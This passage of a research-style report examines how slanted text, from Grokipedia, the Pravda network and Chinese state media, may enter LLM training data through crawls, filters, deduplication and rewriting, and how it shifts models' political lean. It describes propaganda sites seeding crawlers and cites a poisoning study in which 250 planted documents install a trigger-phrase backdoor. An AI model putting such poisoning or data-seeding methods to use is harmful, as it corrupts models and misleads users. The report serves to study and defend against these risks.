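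The researchers estimated the detector's false-alarm rate from pages crawled before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text and nearly every flag had to be a mistake. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two. They estimated the catch rate, the share of AI text that the detector flags, from collections of text whose origin was already known.

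After correction, about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
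| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The most central tier includes WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least central tiers consist mainly of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Differences in language, page length and type of address explain very little of the gap between the top and bottom tiers. The two least central tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021.

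The researchers give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the overall figure, but the uncertainty is probably larger. Binoculars performed no better than chance on many of the actual web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, which detected only 36% of the AI text in the test collection in languages other than English. The researchers also had to make an assumption about whether the detectors have become better or worse at recognizing text from newer models, because the data can't show this. The true figure could well be several percentage points higher or lower, though errors of this size could not account for the whole rise since 2022.

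The 24% figure covers the whole crawl, including pages people wrote many years ago. New pages contain more AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by Dolezal and colleagues, who found that AI had written or helped write about 35% of the new English pages that the Internet Archive saved by mid-2025.

None of this measures political slant. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished counts the same as one a chatbot wrote from scratch, and the researchers did not sort pages by subject. Grokipedia itself would contribute little. Even if CCBot had fetched all 5.9 million pages on the site map, they would make up less than 0.3% of the pages in the October crawl, though a larger share of the text because the articles are long.

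### What an audit of propaganda sites found

Propaganda sites offer a more direct test of how politically slanted text gets into crawls. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl's public index for sites from several known Russian and Chinese operations. It then tested whether a language model had learned any of their text, and published the results in *Pravda in the pipeline* in April 2026.

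The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's purpose is to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes this increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and site map, which make its pages easy for a crawler to find, and partly to a probable rise in the priority that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, gave the site. The site was still adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

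Glassbridge, a Chinese network of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names, was much less successful. Many of its sites are in Common Crawl, but they load their articles with a script, so the copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. This was an unintended effect of the sites' modern template. Press releases on some of the same sites loaded without a script, and Common Crawl archived them in full.

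To find out what a model had learned, DFRLab gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. The base version has had pretraining but no post-training. A finished chatbot is less suitable for this test because post-training can hide what the model has memorized.

The results were mixed:

- Llama continued a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
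- It also reproduced most of a press release in which a Chinese state broadcaster advertised a documentary about the Iraq War.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023.
- DFRLab could not test the Pravda network properly, because most of its articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

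A model that reproduces a long article must have trained on its text, so the RT and documentary results are good evidence that Llama trained on both. They don't show that the text came from Common Crawl, since news articles and press releases often appear on many sites. The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. Models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama may have trained on those pages once without being able to reproduce them. Alternatively, Meta's filters may have removed the pages, which is the explanation DFRLab favors.

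A page in Common Crawl may therefore not be used for training. The Olmo 3 team discarded most of the documents it started with, and other developers use their own filters. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily endorse its claims. It may be able to finish the RT article but still answer, when asked, that the story about the laboratories is false.

DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" what future models say about Russian foreign policy. That goes beyond its evidence, because forty thousand pages are roughly one in 50,000 of those in a single crawl, and nobody knows how many would remain after filtering. But DFRLab reasonably argues that a small number of pages can matter a lot on a subject that few other sites cover. The story about the laboratories was such a subject, and so are many of the obscure people and places in an encyclopedia with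 6 million articles.

### Whether Grokipedia is in any training set

Nobody appears to have published a count of Grokipedia pages in Common Crawl, and no developer appears to have listed Grokipedia among the training sources of a released model. The pages would be easy to count, because Common Crawl's index is public and anyone could search it for Grokipedia as DFRLab did for Pravda. The index probably contains some Grokipedia pages, unless the site's robots.txt blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

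The second gap is harder to fill because most developers don't publish lists of the sites in their web data, and many existing models are too old to have been trained on Grokipedia. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team, for example, used crawls only up to October 2025, the month Grokipedia launched.

Developers could also get the text without crawling the site. Triedman and Mantzarlis released their nearly complete copy of Grokipedia's launch version as a public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Developers could add that copy directly to a training set, as many do with Wikipedia. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained models on 52,304 Grokipedia articles for an experiment, so the text is usable for training. Their experiment doesn't show whether Grokipedia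 has entered any commercial model through a crawl.

### What happens when chatbots cite Grokipedia

The evidence that chatbots look things up in Grokipedia is much better. In March 2026, Law reported finding 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia in an Ahrefs database of millions of prompts and AI answers. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, with far fewer from Copilot and Gemini. The database covers only a sample of what people ask, so the ratio of about 70 Wikipedia citations to each Grokipedia citation is more informative than the totals.

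That ratio is surprisingly low given how few people find Grokipedia through a search engine. Law estimated that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as much search traffic as Grokipedia. Google's AI Overviews, which depend heavily on ordinary search rankings, rarely cite Grokipedia, while ChatGPT does so fairly often.

All of these citations are cases of retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Eldham's higher minimum wage was a good idea. The chatbot's software searches the web, finds the article about the forty-one closed restaurants and adds a passage from it to the model's input. The model then writes an answer slanted against the increase. If the company blocks that encyclopedia from its search results the next day, the chatbot will stop using the article, but the block would not remove a slant that the model had learned in training.

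A chatbot that never cites Grokipedia may still have been trained on it, because language models do not normally store the sources of the information they learn.

Retrieval can still lead to training if people publish chatbots' answers. The person who asked about Eldham might paste the chatbot's reply into a blog post, CCBot might archive the post, and a developer might keep it in a training set. The post might not mention Grokipedia, so a developer who had excluded grokipedia.com could still train on the claim about the restaurants. Each step is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced a claim from Grokipedia through a chatbot's answer into a crawl. The slant may also weaken, because chatbots often combine several sources in one answer.

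Some of Grok's answers are public from the start, because users of the social network X often ask it to check a claim or settle an argument, and it replies in the same thread. Elbouanani and colleagues cite an analysis of 41,735 such exchanges, in which Grok most often supplied information but sometimes acted as a judge. Visokay and colleagues point out that Common Crawl misses many of the big social media platforms, so few of these replies are likely to reach it. The shared Grok conversations that Grokipedia sometimes cites may be easier for a crawler to reach, because they are ordinary web pages.

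SpaceXSI can collect Grok's answers without a crawler. Its terms let logged-in users choose whether the company trains on their conversations, but people who use Grok without logging in give the company the right, where the law allows, to train on what they type and the answers they receive. An answer based on Grokipedia could therefore become training data for a later version of Grok without appearing on the open web.

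## What filtering and mixing do to encyclopedia-style text

Some filters that developers apply to web crawls discard most of the text. FineWeb, an open dataset that the AI company Hugging Face made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, contains 15 trillion tokens, while its "educational" subset, FineWeb-Edu, contains 1.3 trillion. An encyclopedia-style article is probably more likely than the average web page to pass such a filter, for reasons that have little to do with whether it is fair.

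### How a quality classifier works

A language model that can judge web pages well is too slow to run on billions of them, so Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used one only to produce training examples for a much smaller model. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. The team trained the smaller model on 410,000 of those ratings and tested it on the rest. The smaller model turns each page into an embedding and computes a score from it. Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more went into FineWeb-Edu.

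Developers have good reason to use such filters. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb.

But the procedure doesn't check facts. The small model can judge a page only by its wording, layout and subject, and it was trained on another model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it also predict Wikipedia's text better, which suggests that the selected pages resemble Wikipedia. A Grokipedia article on a political subject should score well because of both its subject and its resemblance to Wikipedia. The two Eldham sentences, one about poverty and one about restaurants, would presumably score about the same.

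Other classifiers, like the one in *GLaM*, learn to tell a small collection of good text from the ordinary web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page the score

score = *g* / (*g* + *w*),

where *g* is the probability of the page's text in the good collection and *w* is its probability in the ordinary web. A page that is nine times as likely in the good collection scores 0.9. The score depends on the ratio, so a page can do well largely because it is unlike ordinary web pages. In their experiments, stricter filtering usually improved the resulting models' test scores, but past a certain point it often made the models worse at predicting the good collection itself. They conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing junk, and that the "quality" they measure is close to similarity of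 style or subject. A tidy encyclopedia article benefits from that even when the good collection contains no Wikipedia.

Some of these collections are mostly machine-written. One of the classifiers for IBM's *GneissWeb* dataset (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) was trained with 200,000 examples of good text, and a language model had written 190,000 of them, in forms such as textbooks, blog posts and how-to articles. Such a classifier is unlikely to give a page a lower score for sounding like a language model.

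### What happens when a page is rewritten in Wikipedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much the form of a page affects its classifier score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions of each page with three public classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and two from NVIDIA.

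| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the standard threshold of 3. Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu classifier score in all 26 subject areas that the researchers examined. The average rewritten page still scored well below the threshold, so style alone doesn't get most pages through the filter and matters most for pages that were already close.

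Part of the rise may be justified, since a rewrite can make a messy page clearer. To find out why the scores were so high, the researchers had three people rate each of 100 pages by the criteria the large model had used. These ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's, so the small classifiers probably score too high partly because they were trained on the large model's scores. However, the raters were master's students, and the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

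All three classifiers are also limited to 512 tokens of input, roughly the introduction of a long encyclopedia article, so a slant that appears only in later sections can't affect the score.

How strongly a classifier favors a particular form of text depends on its training examples. For *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) mixed 35 exam questions with their answers into 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifier behind DCLM, another open dataset, was trained to recognize good text from AI-generated instructions and answers and from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It put every question from two of the three exams in the top 5% of pages. A developer who kept only that top 5% would raise the share of such questions about twentyfold. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the exam questions high,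 but the Gaperon team's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, did not.

Thirty-five questions are a small sample, and exam questions are not encyclopedia articles, so this is only indirect evidence about Grokipedia. It does suggest that broader criteria can reduce the advantage of one form of text. Broader criteria may also lower test scores. An AI judge rated the Gaperon models' prose above that of comparable models, but they did worse on standard tests, and developers who compete on those tests may prefer the narrower classifiers. Political balance was not among the Gaperon criteria either.

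Classifiers can also misjudge text that a model has processed. NVIDIA's engineers translated foreign-language web pages into English and kept the ones that scored highly. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, they found after training had begun that some of these pages were adverts and everyday conversations. For the public version of the data, they rechecked the pages with a language model, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

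*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-written encyclopedia text as the standard of quality. The paper extends the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to over 100 languages. To test one of the classifiers on less common languages, the researchers had a language model write encyclopedia-style articles in eight of those languages as examples of good text. The classifier could tell these articles from ordinary web pages even in languages missing from its training data, which the researchers counted as a success. This is a reasonable test of whether a classifier works across languages, but the result also means that a preference for this kind of text in English could spread to other languages along with the classifier.

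### Duplicate removal

Much of Grokipedia began as Wikipedia text, so which of its articles survive duplicate removal depends heavily on how a developer defines a copy.

Penedo and colleagues used a common method called MinHash. The software cuts each page into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages, so the software computes 112 short fingerprints for each page, designed so that any one of them matches between two pages with probability *s*. It sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8 and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 match in at least one group. The probability of that is

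1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

At a similarity of 75%, which the team was aiming for, the formula gives a 77% chance of detection. Suppose that Grok copied a Wikipedia article and changed evenly spaced words, and that no five-word sequence occurs twice in the article. Each changed word alters five sequences, so similarity falls quickly:

| Words changed | Similarity | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 96% |
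| 1 in 20 | 60% | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 0.2% |

Duplicate removal therefore catches articles like the one on the Mejia power station, which repeats Wikipedia's typo, but misses almost anything that Grok has properly rewritten. The published embedding scores for Grokipedia don't measure overlap in wording, so they can't show how many of its articles duplicate removal would discard.

When the software finds a group of duplicates, it keeps one page at random. If the group consists of a Wikipedia article and its near-copy on Grokipedia, each has an even chance of being kept. This doesn't affect slant if the copy is word-for-word, but it could if Grok has changed only a few important words. For example, an article that drops "conspiracy" from "conspiracy theory" a handful of times may still count as a duplicate of the original and replace it. Developers who add Wikipedia as a separate download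 should still have the original, unless they also remove duplicates between their sources.

The effect on Grokipedia as a whole is probably more important. Because Grok rewrote articles on politics and history far more often than those on science and sports, duplicate removal would remove more of the neutral copies and leave more of the political rewrites. The average slant of the remaining Grokipedia text would rise without anyone editing it or selecting for political views. This is an inference from how the method works, since Penedo and colleagues wrote before Grokipedia existed.

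Something similar can happen within an article. *GneissWeb* describes software that finds repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, keeps the first occurrence and deletes the rest. Suppose a Grokipedia article copies three paragraphs from Wikipedia's article on Eldham and rewrites the fourth. If the software processes Wikipedia's article first, only the rewritten paragraph of the Grokipedia article would remain. In the opposite order, Wikipedia's article would lose the three shared paragraphs. IBM ran the software separately on many slices of the data, so this happens only when both articles are in the same slice.

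Developers also disagree about how widely to search for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed them across all 96 snapshots, but this barely improved the models they trained. In a 2013 snapshot, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% removed, because it contained more adverts and keyword lists. Good pages evidently tend to recur across crawls. The team then removed duplicates only within each snapshot. Under that policy, an unchanged Grokipedia article can enter the dataset once for every crawl that archives it.

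The Gaperon team used English web data that had been deduplicated across 99 snapshots, then repeated documents more often if they had originally had many copies. A Grokipedia near-copy that displaced a widely copied Wikipedia article during deduplication could receive those extra repetitions.

### Developers who rewrite the web themselves

Many developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them, often in the style of Wikipedia. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, includes an instruction to paraphrase text in high-quality English "as in sentences on Wikipedia". Emami Gohari and colleagues report that about 30% of that dataset, or 1.9 trillion tokens, is synthetic text of this general kind. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA applied five rewriting instructions to another tier of pages from 110 snapshots and gained 2.1 trillion tokens.

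Encyclopedia style may not always be favored. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained small models on equal parts of original and rewritten web text and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original text only (high-scoring part of FineWeb) | 11.82 |
| The same, half of it rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
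| Original text only (DCLM) | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers for a FAQ | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as math problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style improved on the original text, but a better selection of unrewritten pages did better, and more structured formats did better still. A developer who follows these results would turn the Eldham article into a table or a list of questions.

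The tests in the main experiments cover knowledge, reading, reasoning and math, but not political lean, so they don't show whether a slant survives rewriting. Several of the instructions in *Nemotron-CC* tell the model to restate only what the text contains. A model that follows them won't add the fall in poverty to an article that mentions only the forty-one closed restaurants, so a slant that comes from the choice of facts should mostly survive. Wording is less predictable, because a model might replace "plunder" with "extraction", or the reverse, depending on which words it tends to use. Condensing a page also means leaving some of it out, which could add a slant or remove one.

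Rewriting can also hide where a text came from. A partisan blog post usually sounds partisan, but an encyclopedia-style paraphrase could keep its claims and lose the tone that would have alerted a reader or triggered a keyword filter.

A single rewriting model can leave its habits on an enormous amount of text. Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 math problems produced by one small model and found that 7,619 began with the word "Problem:". This formatting habit is harmless, but a consistent political slant could spread in the same way.

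Two other findings suggest that rewriting could increase the influence of a slanted page. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewritten low-quality pages made useful training text when mixed with good original pages, so a page that a classifier rejects may still enter the training data in rewritten form. And *Nemotron-CC* text works particularly well as training data, which *Physics of Language Models* (2026) attributes partly to its variety. In earlier experiments from the same project, a model could reliably recall a fact when its training text had stated it in several ways. Rewriting the Eldham article in five formats might therefore teach a model its claims better than five identical copies would.

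### How much of a training set could be Grokipedia

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale, though several of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 5.9 million | Site map in August 2026; assumes that the developer has all of them |
| Average length | 3,000 tokens | Assumption |
| Web text before quality filtering | 15 trillion tokens | Size of FineWeb |
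| Share of the web kept | One tenth | Close to FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion |
| Share of Grokipedia kept | Half | Assumption |
| Times repeated | Three | Assumption; GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times |

The articles come to 17.7 billion tokens, or about 0.12% of the unfiltered text. The filter keeps 8.85 billion of those tokens and 1.5 trillion tokens overall, which raises the share to about 0.6%. Training on the Grokipedia articles three times and everything else once brings it to just under 1.8%. In general, as long as the result is small,

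share ≈ (articles × length × share of articles kept × repeats) / (web text × share of web kept).

Filtering and repetition multiply the share by about 15 in this example. The resulting share is less than half of Wikipedia's 4.5% in LLaMA, but more than 40 times the 0.04% in *Olmo 3*.

This estimate is probably too high for most developers. If Common Crawl held only a fifth of Grokipedia's pages, the final figure would be about 0.35%. Three repeats is also a high assumption for a site that no developer is known to have singled out. A looser filter would give encyclopedia-style text less of an advantage. IBM's filter kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so even if every Grokipedia article passed, the share without repeats would be only 0.18%. Adding code, math and other material would lower it further.

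The least certain input is the share of Grokipedia that a classifier would keep. It would also be one of the easiest to measure, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a nearly complete copy of Grokipedia's launch version are both public.

### Obscure subjects

An average over the whole training set hides large differences between subjects. Thousands of good pages discuss minimum wages in general, but far fewer discuss what happened in Eldham.

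In an invented example, a crawl contains a slanted encyclopedia article of 3,000 tokens about Eldham's wage increase, a neutral article of 1,000 tokens from another encyclopedia, and ten pages of 500 tokens each from local businesses and a local newspaper. The slanted article supplies 3,000 of the 9,000 tokens, or a third. A quality classifier then keeps both encyclopedia articles and one newspaper page, and the developer includes each encyclopedia article three times. The slanted article now supplies 9,000 of 12,500 tokens, or 72%. Without the neutral article, it would supply 95%.

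FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to reject pages about places and business, so it might also discard the slanted article and keep the neutral one, leaving no slanted text on that subject. Across millions of obscure subjects, both outcomes would occur many times. A developer who saw only that Grokipedia made up 1% or 2% of the data could not tell on which subjects it was the main source.

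## What training on slanted text does to a model

The cleanest way to measure how slanted pages change a model would be to train two large models from scratch on data that is identical except for those pages, but that is extremely expensive. Researchers instead train an existing model further on a chosen set of documents. One group has done this with Grokipedia and another with Chinese state media.

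### Training on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia

In the November 2026 Grokipedia experiment, Elbouanani and colleagues collected political articles and politicians' biographies from Wikipedia and kept the 52,304 that had a counterpart on Grokipedia. They then trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions. They trained each model on its articles once, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger. To save computing power, they used a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

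The models then debated other language models playing users on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. Each user had one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and argued for or against a proposition over five turns. Users of every orientation argued both sides, with reasons typical of that orientation. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. This design separates a model's response to left-wing or right-wing reasoning from its opinion of the proposition.

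A panel of language models labeled the replies. A reply adopts the user's argument if it endorses the argument without a meaningful reservation or builds on it. The main measure is

gap = chance of adopting a left-wing user's argument − chance of adopting a right-wing user's argument,

in percentage points at the end of the debate. It is adjusted for the side the user took, the user's apparent expertise and style, and how far apart the user and the model were at the start. A positive gap means that the model is more receptive to left-wing users.

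| Version of the model | Gap, Qwen3-8B | 95% interval | Gap, Qwen3-32B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.2 | 13.3 to 19.2 | +14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Trained on Wikipedia | +13.1 | 10.9 to 15.3 | +8.6 | 6.6 to 10.7 |
| Trained on Grokipedia | −1.2 | −3.5 to 1.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 to 1.2 |

Both original models clearly favored left-wing arguments, as did the other two models in the study, an older Qwen and a Llama. Across all four, even when users defended the conservative side of a proposition, the models adopted the arguments of 37% of left-wing users and only 11% of radical-right ones.

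Training on Grokipedia removed almost all of the gap. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed it, by 3.1 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger, although the smaller model's change could be chance. For the larger model, Wikipedia narrowed the gap about two-fifths as much as Grokipedia did. Further training on any encyclopedia might change a model, so the best estimate of the effect of Grokipedia's slant is the difference between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia versions. That difference is 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

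Training on Grokipedia moved both models to the right, which brought them close to treating the two sides equally. The final gap between the sides doesn't differ significantly from zero for either model, so the experiment doesn't show that either came to favor the right. People who worry about a right-wing slant and people who think chatbots lean left can both find support in these results.

The models ended up near zero because they started 14 to 16 points to the left and this amount of training on Grokipedia happened to move them about that far. A model that started out even-handed might have ended up favoring right-wing users, and a second pass over the articles might have moved these two models further. The researchers used only one amount of text and only models that already leaned left, so they didn't test either possibility.

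The experiment also differs greatly from normal pretraining. The models trained only on encyclopedia articles about politics, with no further training before the debates. Grokipedia would make up less than 2% of the text in a real training set, even by a generous estimate, and post-training would follow.

The researchers also did not report how the training changed the models' own opinions. A model might become more receptive to a user who says that Eldham's minimum wage closed forty-one restaurants, but still give the same answer as before when asked whether minimum wages are a good idea. It could also change its answer without becoming more receptive to that user.

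Two details call for some caution. The gap would shrink if a retrained model adopted fewer arguments from everyone, and the paper's chart of the retrained models shows only relative rates, which don't show the overall level. A general drop in adoption can't fully explain the smaller model's result, because its relative preference also shifted toward right-wing users. The researchers also used a single random seed, so the intervals reflect differences between propositions, not between training runs. A fluke is unlikely because both models moved in the same direction by a wide margin, but the exact figures could well change if the training were repeated.

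### State media in ordinary training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, on whether governments that control the press also influence language models. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media.

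The researchers first looked for state-coordinated text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with a state-coordinated article. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only at its source. When they matched both by wording, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common.

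Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The other 88% came from elsewhere, often as passages within longer pages, so a developer who blocked every known government and news site would have missed them.

The researchers tested whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, much as DFRLab did with propaganda articles. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

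The third study is the most important one here, because it changed a model's training data. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state-coordinated articles

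The researchers saved each copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave every saved version the same English instruction training so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the answers of the original model, which had received only the instruction training. If the extra documents had no effect, the new version's answer would be more favorable to the Chinese government than the original's about half the time.

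After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state media called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. The general result also held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

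The comparison of the three kinds of text indicates that the scripted content itself mattered. If Chinese text made the model more favorable simply because people in China tend to write more favorably about their country, ordinary Chinese pages should have had about the same effect as scripted news, and they didn't. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, not by how much, so many of the changes could have been slight.

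The last three studies tested commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated to hide their original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they judged the Chinese answer more favorable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The pattern also appeared in several other models, with a language model as the judge, and in answers to real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

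The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. The less free a country's press was, the more likely the models were to describe its government more favorably in its own language than in English.

| Study | What Waight and colleagues compared | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State-coordinated articles and an open training set | That the text is present |
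| 2 | Completions of state-coordinated and ordinary phrases | That commercial models probably trained on the text |
| 3 | Llama 2 before and after training on each kind of text | Cause and effect, in a small open model |
| 4 | Answers to the same questions in Chinese and English | That language changes the answer, but not why |
| 5 | The same, with real users' questions | The same |
| 6 | 37 countries with different levels of press freedom | A correlation |

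Only the third study shows that slanted training text causes slanted answers. In the fourth and fifth, the researchers changed the language of the question, and Chinese text differs from English text in many ways apart from government scripts. Censorship removes criticism, for example, and a company may post-train its model less thoroughly in some languages. The 37-country pattern has similar alternative explanations, but a general tendency to be more positive in certain languages isn't one of them, because the pattern did not hold for questions about the United States or China.

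Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them. They seem to be right that there is an effect. It is still unknown how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state-coordinated text, because nobody outside the companies can remove that text and retrain the models.

### Dose and dilution

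The effect of slanted text presumably depends on how much of it there is and how much other text covers the same subject. A simple model shows how the two interact. Suppose that a share *q* of the text about a subject comes from a slanted encyclopedia with an average slant of *s*, and that everything else about the subject has an average slant of *r*. A language model that merely imitated this mixture would have an average slant of

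lean = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Suppose the encyclopedia scores 1 and everything else scores 0, on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (entirely against minimum wages). If the encyclopedia supplies 1.8% of the text about minimum wages in general, the model's lean is 0.018, which would be hard to detect. If it supplies 72% of the text about Eldham, as in the earlier invented example, the lean on that subject is 0.72.

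Language models learn to distinguish kinds of text rather than simply averaging their training data. An assistant's answers usually sound more like an encyclopedia than a forum post, so encyclopedias may influence those answers more than their share of the data would suggest. Waight and colleagues warn that their experiment put the slanted text late in training, when text probably has more influence than it does earlier. Developers increasingly save high-quality sources for the end of pretraining, which could also give an encyclopedia more influence.

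The formula also assumes that the effect of slanted text depends on its share of the training data, not its absolute amount. Research on deliberate attacks gives some reason to doubt this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The same number was enough even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

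The trigger-phrase result does not show that 250 slanted articles could change a model's politics. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently, and the models behaved normally without it. A broad political lean would have to change answers to ordinary questions, and the model has learned about a subject like minimum wages from thousands of other pages. An obscure subject like Eldham falls between these two cases, because adding trillions of tokens about other things may not weaken the slanted article's effect much.

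What the Grokipedia experiment implies for pretraining depends heavily on whether the amount of slanted text or its share of the training data matters more for a broad lean. Under the generous assumptions of the earlier calculation, a model would train on about 27 billion tokens of Grokipedia, counting repeats. That is over 150 times as many as Qwen3-32B was trained on in the experiment, but they would be mixed with 56 times as much other text. Pretraining could therefore have a larger effect than the experiment found if the amount matters more, but the effect would be far smaller if the share does. Neither Elbouanani and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues tested different proportions of slanted and ordinary text, so their results can't settle the question.

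Some evidence comes from models that went through ordinary pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified the political leaning of documents in the open training sets behind three families of models and related that leaning to the models' attitudes on eight policy issues. Because the three families have separate training sets, the result is less likely to come from one unusual dataset. Studying these models avoids the problem of artificially concentrated text, but it can show only a correlation.

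### Language, model size and post-training

In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news had the strongest effect when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. The effect carried over mainly to languages that share written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. Among the other languages, traditional Chinese and Japanese showed the largest effects, followed by Korean, though English answers also changed.

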